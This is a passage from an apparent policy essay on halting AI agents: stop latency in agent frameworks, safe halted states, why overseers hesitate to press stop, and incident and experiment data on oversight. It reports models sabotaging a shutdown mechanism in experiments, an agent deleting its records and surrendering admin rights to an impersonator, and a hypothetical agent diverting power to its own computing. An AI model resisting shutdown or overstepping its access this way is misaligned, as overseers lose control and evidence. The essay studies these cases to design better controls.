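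In all six frameworks, at least one way of running a tool let an action finish after the framework had reported the cancellation. The employee would see "cancelled", and the €8,000 would leave the account a moment later. Khan ranks this below some of the other failures because it affects only the one action in progress. That is less reassuring for a bank than for a wholesaler, because the bank's one action might be a transfer of €50 million.

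Pausing an agent doesn't always stop everything it is doing. Five of the frameworks can hold an action until a person approves it. But if the agent requests two actions in the same step and only one needs approval, the framework holds that one and lets the other go ahead. Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph, and all 577 actions that shared a step with an approval request took effect during the pause, while none of the 331 actions in later steps did. When real AI models ran the agents, actions took effect during a pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and the problem didn't arise, so it is probably less common in ordinary use than in those runs.

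The protocols that link agents to other systems guarantee even less. *Airlock* (2026), a study of how to contain failures among groups of agents, compares their stop controls. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools, the recipient of a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work". Under A2A, a protocol for passing tasks between agents, the recipient tries to cancel the task but doesn't guarantee success.

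*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) lists what a correct stop should achieve inside the program that runs an agent. After accepting the stop, the program should start no tools and send no requests to the model. It should also withdraw any approval requests still waiting for an answer and stop any helper agents. Both of these steps are easy to overlook. If an approval request stays on a manager's screen, he might click "approve" twenty minutes after his colleague stopped the agent.

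Khan's solution is a gate outside the framework that every action must pass through before it takes effect. The gate blocked all the failures in the tests and added about a millisecond to each change an agent made. But it works only if the agent can't bypass it. If the wholesaler's agent can also pay suppliers through the accounting software's own bank connection, the gate has to cover that route too.

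### Repairing half-finished work

A *transaction* is a group of changes that a database makes together or not at all. If the wholesaler deletes each batch of originals in one transaction, a kill leaves either all 100 or none of them, and nobody has to search for the 60 duplicates. But the wholesaler's database cannot include a bank transfer or an email in the same transaction unless the bank and the email service take part.

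The wholesaler can make payments safe to repeat by giving each invoice a unique reference. The bank ignores any second instruction with the same reference, so a restarted agent can send the eighteenth payment again without paying twice. This matters because LangGraph restarts an interrupted step from the beginning. In Khan's tests, an action that came before an approval request in the same step happened twice. Three other frameworks avoided this by keeping a record of completed work.

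A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the agent's progress, and restoring one can make matters worse. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course while running, distinguishes the agent's context, which developers can always restore, from its effects on the world, which they can only partly reverse. If the wholesaler restores a checkpoint from 1 p.m., the agent will have no record of the payments it made in the following hour, and without unique references it may make them all again. The wholesaler should therefore compare the checkpoint with the bank's records before letting the agent continue.

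For actions that have already taken effect, the usual remedy is *compensation*, a further action that counteracts the first, such as asking for a refund. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the *saga*, a long job split into small transactions that each have a compensating action. If the job fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps. *POLAR* (2026) describes a method that works out such a recovery sequence before an agent acts, so a person can inspect it before approving the action. The employee would then know that there is no reliable way to recover a payment to an unknown account.

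Compensating for an action often doesn't fully undo it. A supplier who is paid by mistake and then asked to return the money has still seen the amount, and may refuse. *Task-State Governance* (2026) warns against a "dangerous illusion of complete reversibility" and proposes that the rollback screen mark every effect the software cannot compensate for automatically. That seems essential, because an employee who sees a button labelled "undo" will reasonably expect it to undo everything.

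### How well automatic undo works

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, built a system that adds automatic compensation to existing agents. It logs every tool the agent uses, with its inputs and results. When something fails, RAC retries, then looks for an alternative tool, and finally rolls the work back. It uses the log to work out which actions depended on which, and reverses the dependent ones first. Developers can specify pairs of actions, such as "cancel flight" to reverse "book flight", or RAC can use a language model to find them.

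On simulated customer-service tasks, an ordinary LangGraph agent succeeded in 82 per cent of airline tasks, 90 per cent of retail tasks and 45 per cent of telecoms tasks. With RAC, the figures were 97, 100 and 99 per cent. A run could count as a success if the agent declined the task and left no unwanted effects. That is a sensible measure for a safety system, but it doesn't show that RAC often had to undo anything.

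One of the researchers' harder tests comes closer to the wholesaler's problem. An agent had to book flights for three people, but the researchers made the third booking always fail, so the agent had to cancel the first two. The ordinary agent failed in all three runs, even with instructions on how to recover. RAC succeeded in two out of three. With a more capable model, GPT-5.4, it failed all three times, which Perera and colleagues attribute to hallucination, meaning the model made things up. Three runs are too few for a reliable failure rate. The paper's results for one planning problem are also inconsistent, with one table showing that RAC succeeded in all three runs and another showing that it succeeded in only one. Still, nobody should rely on a system that sometimes fails to cancel two flight bookings to reverse a morning's payments unsupervised.

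The wholesaler would need to change two features of RAC. If RAC finds no compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects, so it might find nothing to undo after an agent sends an email full of customer data. It would be safer to list such actions as unresolved and have a person deal with them. RAC also responds to a failure by retrying and looking for alternatives, because it is designed to help agents finish their tasks. It should not look for another way to make a payment that someone has deliberately blocked.

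### A test of a safe halted state

The AI Act does not define "safe state", and neither does any other instrument in Perez's survey. The closest is a 2026 Chinese rule for chatbots that imitate people, which requires a provider that stops its service because of a major security threat to store the relevant records.

An inspector could use six conditions to judge whether an interrupted agent has reached a safe halted state:

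1. No new actions begin. The inspector checks this at the bank and in the databases, because the agent's own status screen may be wrong.
2. Someone has accounted for every pending action as finished, cancelled or unresolved, and a named person is dealing with the unresolved ones.
3. The agent's access no longer works, which a tester confirms by trying the old credentials.
4. The evidence survives in a place the agent cannot reach.
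5. Any essential service that relied on the agent continues at an agreed minimum level.
6. The company has decided who may restart the agent and what they must check first.

Stop latency includes the time until pending actions end. If nobody cancels the scheduled payments, stop latency is three hours, even if the program halts within a second of the employee pressing stop. A log can make it easier to account for pending actions. *Agentao* (2026) presents a design for a program that runs agents and logs whether each action finished, failed or was cancelled, so that no started action is left without a recorded outcome.

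Withdrawing access should not depend on the agent's cooperation. Perez cites experiments with thirteen AI models in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs to finish a task. The experiments were artificial and do not show how often this happens in practice, but they are a good reason to keep the controls out of the agent's reach. Expiring credentials help. If the agent's access to the bank lapses every five minutes unless a separate program renews it, the employee can end that access by stopping the renewals, even if she cannot find the agent. Expiry would not cancel the 5 p.m. payments, because the bank already has those instructions.

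An agent can also be too willing to stop. In another case Perez describes, a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner and told the agent what to do. The agent shut down, but it also deleted its files, destroying evidence, and gave the stranger its administrator privileges. Whoever receives a stop command therefore needs a way to check who sent it, and the command should never give the agent permission to delete its own records.

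For most agents, the condition on essential services is easy to meet. The wholesaler, for example, needs someone who can pay urgent invoices by hand. The condition is far harder to meet for an agent that allocates electricity. Perez imagines one that diverts power to its own computing and takes down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent would not restart the plants, which might take days to recover. Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an interruption, such as enough water or enough staff to triage patients. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have made developers consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

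Restarting an agent can bring the danger back. Kollmorgen's guide requires that resetting a machine's stop function not create a hazard, and the same rule suits agents. Before the wholesaler restarts its agent, it should correct the source of the bank details, match the eighteenth invoice with the bank's records and remove the duplicate customers. It should then run the agent on a few old invoices with payments switched off.

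### Why the law might leave the term open

Some will reply that lawmakers were right not to define a safe state, because it differs so much from one system to another. Standing still is usually safe for a factory robot but not for a self-driving car in the fast lane of a motorway. Software that ranks job applicants can switch off, but a grid controller has to hand over to something else. A definition that suited one of these systems could be dangerous for another, and the Act covers too many uses to list.

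This is a good argument against writing one particular state into the Act, but a much weaker one for asking providers no questions at all. IEC 60204-1 also covers machines that differ greatly, and it lists the possible stops and leaves the choice to a risk evaluation. The six conditions similarly let the wholesaler either finish a batch of records or reverse it, but require it to know which it has done. Simple systems would pass quickly. Software that only ranks applicants, for example, has no payments to cancel.

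The more serious difficulty is that companies would choose a definition of "safe" that is easy to meet. A provider could declare its agent safe whenever the program is not running. The wholesaler's agent would then count as safe even while €21,000 waited to leave the bank. The provider should therefore have to state what it considers a safe state, how the system reaches it, how long that takes and what may still happen afterwards. The deployer would have to add the systems it has connected, because the provider may not know about them. A market surveillance authority could then ask for a demonstration in which someone kills the agent halfway through a payment and the company shows where the money is.

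## Whether anyone will press the button under production pressure

An overseer can have a clear alert, a working button and a safe way to halt an agent, and still let the agent run. She may expect work to pile up and her manager to ask why if she stops it over a false alarm, and there is a good chance nothing bad will happen if she does nothing. *Production pressure* is the influence of output, deadlines and revenue on people who could stop work for safety. It is one reason people don't use a stop button, but accident records show that people also fail to act when stopping would have no downside for them.

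### How blame raises the threshold

Stopping is worthwhile when the chance of a real fault, p, times the harm that stopping would still prevent, R, exceeds the cost of stopping, K. This means p must be greater than K/R. For the shop's refund agent, that threshold was about 1.1 per cent (€5,000 divided by €468,000).

The overseer may wait for much stronger evidence, because a needless stop also has a cost for her. Call it B, perhaps a lost bonus or a bad review, and suppose she gives it the same weight as the shop's money. She suffers B only if the agent turns out to be working properly, so she stops it when:

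p × R > K + (1 − p) × B

This is the same as p > (K + B)/(R + B). If B is €20,000, her threshold is 5.1 per cent. When the chance of a fault is 3 per cent, she leaves the agent running, which saves the shop €5,000 but exposes it to an expected loss of about €14,000.

She may also feel the harm less than the delay from stopping, because the delay shows up in today's figures, while the harm may surface months later or fall on people she never meets. If she counts only a tenth of R, her threshold rises to 37 per cent.

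An operator can look too cautious even if she gets every decision right. Suppose she receives 100 warnings, each with a 3 per cent chance of being a real fault, and stops the agent every time. The stops cost €500,000 and avert about €1.4 million of losses on average. But about 97 of them are needless, and the losses she prevented never appear in the accounts. A manager who looks only at the share of false alarms will conclude that she stops the agent too often.

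An employer could try to correct this by punishing missed faults more heavily. If an overseer cared only about blame, lowering her threshold to 1.1 per cent would require punishing a missed fault about 93 times as severely as a needless stop. That is unrealistic and would make her a liability sponge, whereas reducing B is much easier.

### Why pilots land when the rules tell them not to

Airline pilots have a well-defined equivalent of a stop button, the *go-around*, in which they abandon the landing, climb away and try again. Most airlines require one when an approach is *unstable*, meaning that below a set height the aircraft is, for example, too fast, off its path or not yet in its landing configuration. In *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a report to the Flight Safety Foundation, Blajev and Curtis (2017) estimate that crews comply in about 3 per cent of unstable approaches.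 Pilots almost never go around in these cases even though they have the authority and training to do so and a strong personal interest in landing safely.

The report's survey of 2,340 pilots gives only weak support to the obvious explanation, commercial pressure. Depending on the group, 3 to 7 per cent said their company reprimands pilots for going around, while 43 to 50 per cent said it reprimands them for flying unstable approaches. The most informative comparison involves pilots who had both landed from an unstable approach and gone around in the previous five years. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to recall one of the two events.

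| Pilots' average rating | Landed anyway | Went around |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of commercial pressure to land (out of 4) | 1.60 | 1.43 |
| Influence of peer and professional pressure to land (out of 4) | 1.81 | 1.55 |
| How risky or unmanageable the instability seemed (out of 6) | 2.36 | 4.20 |

The pilots who landed mostly thought there was little danger. In terms of the threshold, they judged p × R to be small, and few reported a large B. Memory may exaggerate the difference, since a landing that ended well probably seems safer afterwards. People may also not notice how pressure affects their judgment of risk. The study randomly assigned which event each pilot recalled, but not the decision the pilot had made at the time.

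Pilots also learn from experience to ignore the rule. FlightGlobal notes that much of the time an unstable landing has no bad consequences. Blajev and Curtis describe a "normalization of deviance", in which breaking a rule gradually becomes the accepted way to work.

The pilots may be partly right that the rule to go around after every unstable approach is too strict. Crews report that one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. Between 3.5 and 4 per cent of approaches are unstable, so if crews always obeyed, a million approaches would lead to 35,000 to 40,000 go-arounds, of which 3,500 to 4,000 would have potentially hazardous outcomes. Blajev and Curtis suggest letting crews relax some limits in good conditions if they agree to do so before descending. A company that tells its overseers to halt an AI agent at every small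 anomaly should expect them to ignore the instruction too.

Better decisions could still prevent many accidents, though probably fewer than the report suggests. Its summary says that going around could prevent 54 per cent of all accidents. That estimate applies an 83 per cent figure from a study of runway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the runway, to all approach and landing accidents. If the figure holds only for excursions, which are about a third of accidents, going around could prevent about 27 per cent.

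### The platforms that kept feeding Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988 an explosion on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, started a disaster that killed 167 people. Two neighbouring platforms, Tartan and Claymore, sent their oil ashore through a pipeline that joined Piper Alpha's. Drawing on Lord Cullen's public inquiry, Macleod and Richardson (2018) explain in *Piper Alpha* that a shutdown valve on Piper Alpha apparently failed to close tightly. Oil from the other two platforms then flowed back to Piper Alpha, poured out of a broken pipe and fed a fire around the gas lines.

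The first explosion on Piper Alpha came at about 10 p.m., and the first gas line burst at about 10.20. Tartan began shutting down its oil production only at about 10.40, and Claymore at about 11. Macleod and Richardson think that shutting the oil lines earlier would probably have made a difference, but that nobody could have emptied the gas lines quickly enough. They consider the platform doomed once the first gas line burst, so a stop could have saved it only within about twenty minutes of the first explosion.

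Accounts differ on why the neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil. Road Safety Education Victoria's *SS4U Module 1 Tutorial case study Piper Alpha* attributes this to company pressure to maintain production. Macleod and Richardson attribute it to the loss of communications between the platforms from the first explosions. Their engineering account is more detailed and deserves more weight, but both explanations could be true. A manager who can't contact the burning platform knows exactly what he will lose by shutting down, but not that his oil is feeding the fire. The loss of communications makes Piper Alpha weaker evidence that people put profit before safety than it might seem.

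The need to keep producing is easier to see on Piper Alpha itself, where a pump that returned liquid from the gas plant to the oil pipeline stopped fifteen minutes before the explosion and the operators could not restart it. According to Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha*, all three platforms would have had to shut down without such a pump. The operators probably turned to the spare, not knowing that its safety valve had been removed for maintenance, and it leaked. Macleod and Richardson do not think it was unreasonable to consider the spare, given what the operators knew. But people naturally look for a way to restart a machine when three platforms depend on it.

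Managers showed the same bias in how they ran the platform's fire pumps, and they had years to reconsider. Staff switched the pumps from automatic to manual whenever divers were in the water, in case the inlets sucked one in. Divers were in the water so often that the pumps usually stayed on manual, and on the night of the fire nobody could get through the smoke to start them. Everyone could imagine a colleague's injury, while a fire that threatened all 226 people on board seemed remote. Other rigs disabled the automatic start only while divers were working close to the inlets. A company makes the same kind of mistake if it switches off an automatic trip because the trip keeps halting an agent on busy days. It should at least switch the trip back on afterwards.

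### Riders who walked past the button

On 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and the machinery caught his shirt and tightened it around his throat. According to Perez, riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and nobody pressed the marked stop button beside them. Two people pulled at him briefly and moved on. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that about twelve people walked past before someone called emergency services after roughly 18 minutes. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5.21 a.m., and the man died ten days later.

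None of the riders would have lost money or upset a manager by pressing the button. They may not have noticed it, understood how serious the situation was, or thought they were allowed to use it. Each may also have assumed that someone else would act. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students overhear a staged seizure through an intercom. Eighty-five per cent of those who believed they were the only listener went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who believed four others could hear it.

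Perez cites a study of CCTV footage from several countries in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. Davis station was an exception, but it shows that nobody may press a stop button even when people can see it and are allowed to use it.

Commercial pressure and bystander inaction need different remedies. An employee under pressure knows that stopping is her decision but worries about the consequences, so her employer has to make stopping less risky for her. A bystander needs to know that the decision is his. If six people at a company receive the same alert about an agent, each may assume that another is handling it, and protecting them from punishment won't help. The company should assign each alert to one named person and pass it to someone else if she doesn't respond.

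Assigned responsibility seems to have helped in Washington, where a station manager shut down an escalator about 57 seconds after a rider fell, according to WMSC's *Rhode Island Ave B04 Escalator Inspection* (2026). The manager had no reason to wait for someone else to act, though one quick response proves little.

After the death at Davis, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. On 31 July the same escalator caught a woman's clothing, and she suffered a hand injury. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the person ahead of her pressed the button, and Perez puts the delay at about two minutes. The campaign may well have helped, but so may the publicity about the death, and this time another rider was right beside her. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) goes a little further than a sign by telling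 riders to look for the stop buttons as they approach.

Publicising a stop button also invites misuse. Perez writes that Washington's transit authority chose not to publicise the stop buttons on its escalators because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only in 1989, after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. The authority had given the frequent, minor harm of needless stops too much weight relative to the rare case in which someone would die because nobody stopped the escalator.

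### How far this applies to AI agents

None of these people was overseeing an AI agent, and there is little direct evidence about people who are. Anthropic's figures on interruptions of Claude Code mostly cover low-stakes corrections by users who were free to make them. They don't show what an employee does when halting an agent would delay a thousand orders. The best available evidence comes from cases where companies and governments kept automated systems running or held off on stopping them.

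The self-driving car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 is one example. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber had programmed the car to delay braking for one second after it detected an emergency. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. Its developers faced the same tradeoff as a human overseer, and they reduced needless stops by delaying necessary ones too. Uber relied on the safety driver, who was distracted, to respond during that second.

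Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used simple automation rather than modern AI, shows how an organisation can resist stopping for years. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had doubted the legality of the scheme's main method in 2014, before it began. The government had counted on large savings and kept the scheme going until 2019, despite widespread public complaints. A stop button on a caseworker's screen would have made little difference, because the people who could end the scheme wanted the savings.

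In April 2025 OpenAI also released a ChatGPT update despite a warning from some expert testers, who had said that the model felt slightly off. The company gave more weight to its other tests, which looked good. The update made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and OpenAI later said it had made the wrong decision. But it began withdrawing the update three days after the release, which was fairly easy because the previous version was ready to replace it.

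Stopping an agent will sometimes be much easier than abandoning a landing, because pausing software often puts nobody in danger. But companies may come to depend on the agent. Suppose that when the wholesaler first installs its payment agent, its clerks still know how to pay invoices by hand, so stopping the agent for a day costs €2,000. Two years later the clerks have left, and a day's stop costs €30,000 in late fees and lost discounts. If €200,000 is at risk, the probability of loss needed to justify stopping has risen from 1 to 15 per cent, although the button and the rules are the same.

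The estimated cost of an outage depends heavily on what stops. In a 2023 survey by the Uptime Institute, which advises data centres, more than half of respondents said their latest serious outage had cost over $100,000. This is a rough guide to the cost of losing a data centre. When a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers in July 2024, the insurance firm Parametrix estimated the direct losses of America's largest companies at $5.4 billion, which shows what can happen when thousands of companies lose the same service at once. Neither figure is specific to AI, and halting one agent should usually cost far less.

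Lawmakers have concentrated on creating the power to stop AI systems. In *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, McEachran (2026) describes two more American bills from September 2026: the Stop Rogue AI Act, which concerns standards for controlling agents, and the AI Emergency Button Act. McEachran warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations around the world and that organisations need a plan for one. A plan would also make the power easier to use, because an official will hesitate to withdraw a model if hospitals and banks have nothing to replace it.

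### Authority to stop and protection from reprisal

*Stop-work authority* is a company's promise that any worker may stop a job that looks unsafe. Chevron had made that promise before the fire at its refinery in Richmond, California, on 6 August 2012. Workers found a leaking pipe that day and kept the unit running for more than two hours while they tried to deal with it. The pipe then ruptured, and about 15,000 local people sought medical treatment after the fire. The US Chemical Safety Board reported that, in company surveys, employees were less willing to use their stop-work authority in 2010 than in 2008. It listed several reasons why such programmes fail, including the belief that someone more senior should decide, reluctance to delay work and fear of reprisal.

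California's later refinery rule, in force since October 2017, makes some of this authority a legal requirement. Perez explains that every employee must be free to recommend shutting down a unit when the process looks dangerous, and the unit's operator must have the power to order it. The rule also requires a way to report hazards anonymously. Operators no longer need a manager's permission to shut down a unit, which directly addresses one of the Board's points. It is hard to tell whether operators now shut down sooner, because major refinery fires are rare and the rule changed many other things at the same time.

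In a refinery, it makes sense to let most employees only recommend a stop, because an untrained person could cause an accident by shutting a unit down incorrectly. If an AI agent can halt safely, it would be better to let anyone who works with it press stop. A customer-service employee may notice the agent issuing wrong refunds before the assigned overseer does, and she shouldn't have to find the overseer before stopping it.

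American law also protects some people who refuse dangerous work. In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), two maintenance workers had refused to step onto a wire screen from which a colleague had recently fallen to his death. Their employer sent them home without pay and reprimanded them. The Supreme Court upheld the rule protecting workers who refuse a task because they reasonably believe it could kill or seriously injure them. That rule would not usually help someone overseeing an AI system, who is rarely in danger herself.

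The EU AI Act comes closer, but its protection may not cover an overseer who stops an agent. Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act, and she may have no breach to report. She could argue that Article 26(2) requires her employer to give her authority and support, and that punishing her for a reasonable stop takes both away. Lawmakers should state in the Act that employers can't punish reasonable stops, so that she doesn't have to argue this after losing her job. London's railway byelaws could be a model for limiting this protection. They penalise people who activate an emergency system "without reasonable cause", so they don't punish someone who had a good reason but turned out to be wrong.

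Companies can also change which decisions people have to explain. Blajev and Curtis recommend that airlines follow up every unstable approach that continues to a landing, without punishing the crew. For an AI agent, a supervisor would review each stop and each serious alert after which the overseer let the agent keep running. If only stops are reviewed, the overseer will soon learn to avoid reviews by not stopping the agent. Their report does not test this remedy, but a couple of airlines said privately that their crews comply with the go-around rule almost every time. If that is accurate, the 3 per cent figure is not inevitable.

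### Making stops cheap and routine

Toyota's line-stop cord is the best-known example of a stop that people actually use. A worker who sees a defect pulls the cord, and a team leader comes to help. The line stops only if they haven't solved the problem by the time the car reaches the end of that work area. Pulling the cord is therefore mostly a request for help, and most pulls cause little disruption.

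In 2007 BBC News reported that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week, while those at a new Ford truck plant in Michigan pulled theirs twice a week. The BBC attributed the difference to long-standing mistrust between workers and managers at Ford. These counts don't show how many pulls were necessary, and the plants differed in other ways. But two pulls a week in a large factory almost certainly means that workers were letting defects pass, even though Ford had installed the same kind of device.

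An agent could have a similar two-stage stop. When an employee presses the button, the agent's payments are held and a supervisor gets a message. If the supervisor doesn't clear the agent within five minutes, it halts. The payments have to be held from the first press because the faulty refund agent, which loses €1,000 a minute, would otherwise lose €5,000 during five minutes of discussion. An employee will probably press the button much sooner to get a second opinion than to shut down the department on their own authority. A colleague can also help before anyone presses the button. In the go-around survey, 56 per cent of pilots who went around recalled someone prompting the crew to do it, compared with 13 per cent of those who landed.

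Drills make stopping feel normal, provided managers accept the lost output. Netflix has used a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down some of the company's servers at random during working hours, so engineers have to build services that keep working when a server fails. This mainly tests equipment, not people's willingness to stop it, but it also removes much of the reason to fear a shutdown. A company could similarly halt its AI agent without warning on a normal working day. If managers complain about the delay, the overseer will expect the same reaction when she stops the agent over a false alarm.

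A working fallback does most to lower the cost of a stop. The wholesaler could have its staff pay invoices by hand one day a month, which would keep them in practice and show how long the company can manage without the agent. If that cut the cost of a day's stop from €30,000 back to €2,000, the threshold for stopping would return from 15 to 1 per cent, and the overseer could act on a suspicion again. A company that can't afford to stop its agent will find reasons not to, so deployers should have to estimate this cost before they rely on an agent and check it every year.

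## Whether oversight duties change outcomes or only confidence

An oversight duty makes people safer only if it reduces harm. It could instead make them more confident in AI systems that are as dangerous as before, a legitimation effect that critics worry about. Nobody has yet measured how a stop mandate affects the amount of harm. The nearest evidence comes from a study of AI incidents and from experiments in which people check an AI system's advice or report how much they accept it.

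### What stopped harmful AI systems

Perez's incident study uses the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms involving AI. He set aside 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop his coding rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified the other 1,400. In 187 of these, AI was only incidental to the harm. In 972 of the remaining 1,213, either the system kept running or the harm was complete before anyone intervened. Something stopped the system in the other 241.

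| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company's decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical stop built into the system | 32 |

Institutions therefore accounted for 87 per cent of the stops. In 2016, for example, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day after it began producing racist messages. The last row could include both buttons that people pressed and automatic cut-offs, so the table doesn't show how often an overseer changed the outcome.

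Perez also considered whether anyone could have stopped the system in the 972 cases where nobody did. In 340 of them, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but unavailable, either because nobody had the legal or institutional authority to order one (506 cases) or because the technology was missing (126 cases). He found no case in which a stop would have been impossible in principle.

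The pattern is different for agentic systems, which he defines as those that pursue an objective over several steps with limited supervision. They include self-driving cars, patrol robots and software agents. The "available but unused" column below follows from his other totals.

| Type of system | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
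| Non-agentic | 883 | 155 | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 48 | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 120 | 38 | 47 | 5 | 30 |

In 30 of the 35 cases where an agentic system had no stop, the missing element was technology. People who value the button as a last resort can cite those 30 cases. If a mandate had supplied the technology in all of them and someone had used the new stop each time, it would have interrupted 37 per cent of the 82 agentic systems that nobody stopped. The equivalent figure for all 972 incidents is only 13 per cent, because a button does little good when the people in charge want to keep the system running and nobody else can overrule them.

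Critics can point to the 47 agentic systems that had an available stop nobody used. These outnumber the agentic systems without a stop, and a law requiring a button would add nothing where a usable one already existed. Such a law might still help if it also required the company to train someone to use the button and protected that person when they used it.

The study also gives some support to the view that oversight duties are useful mainly for the evidence they produce. Agencies and courts ordered 99 of the 241 stops, and good records would make such orders quicker to obtain and easier to defend.

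### Why the incident figures cannot settle the dispute

The figures depend on difficult judgements. The two models gave the same answer on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 per cent of the retained incidents. Perez resolved the other cases using rules he had fixed in advance. He also rechecked 24 difficult cases in which the models' answers matched, and changed the coding in five.

Such a judgement can change how a case is classified, as one of his own examples shows. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry that its cameras could not distinguish from a bright sky, and the driver died. Perez counts this as a case of missing technology because the car could not detect the hazard. But the driver had a brake pedal, so another researcher might have counted it as a case where a stop was available and nobody used it. The high count for missing authority is also debatable, because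 it includes deepfakes and other fabricated content that spreads on platforms. Perez treats these as legal gaps, although he accepts that nobody can reliably screen such content beforehand.

Most of the agentic systems without a technical stop were physical machines. The 30 cases involved 15 vehicles, 8 robots, 6 software agents and one other system. Six software cases are far too few to support conclusions about agents that pay invoices or write code.

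Because the database contains only reported incidents, the share that nobody stopped could also be very misleading. Suppose AI systems develop 10,000 dangerous faults and overseers stop 9,000 of them in time. If the database records 2 per cent of the successes and 72 per cent of the failures, it will list 180 faults that overseers stopped and 720 that they did not. That gives the same 80 per cent failure rate that Perez found, even though overseers stopped 90 per cent of the faults. Nobody knows the reporting rates, so the study can show how reported incidents end but not how often oversight works.

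Nor does it compare places that have a stop mandate with places that don't.

### Whether overseers correct bad advice

Experiments can avoid the reporting problem because the researchers know when the AI is wrong. Many look for automation bias, which *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes as using a machine's output as a substitute for seeking and weighing information oneself. It causes two kinds of mistake. An overseer may follow a wrong recommendation, such as approving an invalid refund because the agent marked it as valid, or she may miss a problem because no alert appeared, even though the evidence was on her screen.

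In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran a simulated flight task with 80 students. Some students had an automated aid that was usually right. When it failed to flag an event, they responded correctly about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who watched the instruments without an aid. A usually reliable alarm can therefore make people worse at catching the events it misses, which is a serious problem for an overseer who depends on alerts.

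The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has tested whether professionals correct a discriminatory AI. In 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose which one to hire or lend money to. The researchers randomly varied the help they received:

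- 460 decided alone;
- 474 had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality;
- 477 had advice from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

The researchers told the third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, but this group was still as likely to follow the AI's advice as the second group was to follow the fair AI's. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. Those who used the fair AI showed no such preference, and those who used the generic AI discriminated against women.

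The professionals often went against the AI. Even when its overall grade for one applicant was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, meaning reluctance to use a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Although they ignored much of the AI's advice, the professionals still picked up some of its prejudice. Someone who checks only how often overseers disagree with an AI could easily mistake this behaviour for effective oversight.

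The experiment paid participants according to how well their chosen applicants performed, not for being fair. Most would have earned more by following either AI every time, so they had no financial reason to resist the discriminatory one. Many real jobs have similar incentives, and in follow-up interviews participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. But these incentives mean the experiment tested participants' priorities as well as their ability to spot discrimination. The EU Policy Lab (2025), which is part of the Commission, the institution that proposed Article 14, concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

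*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) tested whether people correct large errors better than small ones. Its 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, predicted how American teenagers had ranked in a national maths test, on a scale from 0 to 100. For each group of five teenagers, participants chose advice from an algorithm or from another person, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. The researchers randomly assigned 108 participants to accept the advice unchanged and allowed the other 184 to change it.

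The participants who could change the advice did so 63 per cent of the time, so they did not simply accept it. But their predictions were slightly worse, missing the true rank by an average of 18.0 points instead of 17.4. They adjusted recommendations that were at least 26 points out less often than more accurate ones (60 per cent compared with 64 per cent), and by smaller amounts. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the human monitors failed to act as an "emergency brake".

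That phrase is too strong when applied to a stop button. Participants saw no sign on the screen that a recommendation was off by 26 points, had no information that the algorithm lacked, and got no feedback. The experiment shows that people struggle to find large errors that look like ordinary results. This is a good reason to doubt oversight of risk scores, but a weaker reason to doubt that people would stop an obvious malfunction.

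*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people judged defendants with help from a supposed AI. Incorrect advice affected their judgements, particularly if it arrived before they had made up their own minds. A court could ask a judge to record her view before seeing the AI's score. Someone overseeing ten AI agents cannot form her own view of each action first, but she could decide in advance what would make her stop them.

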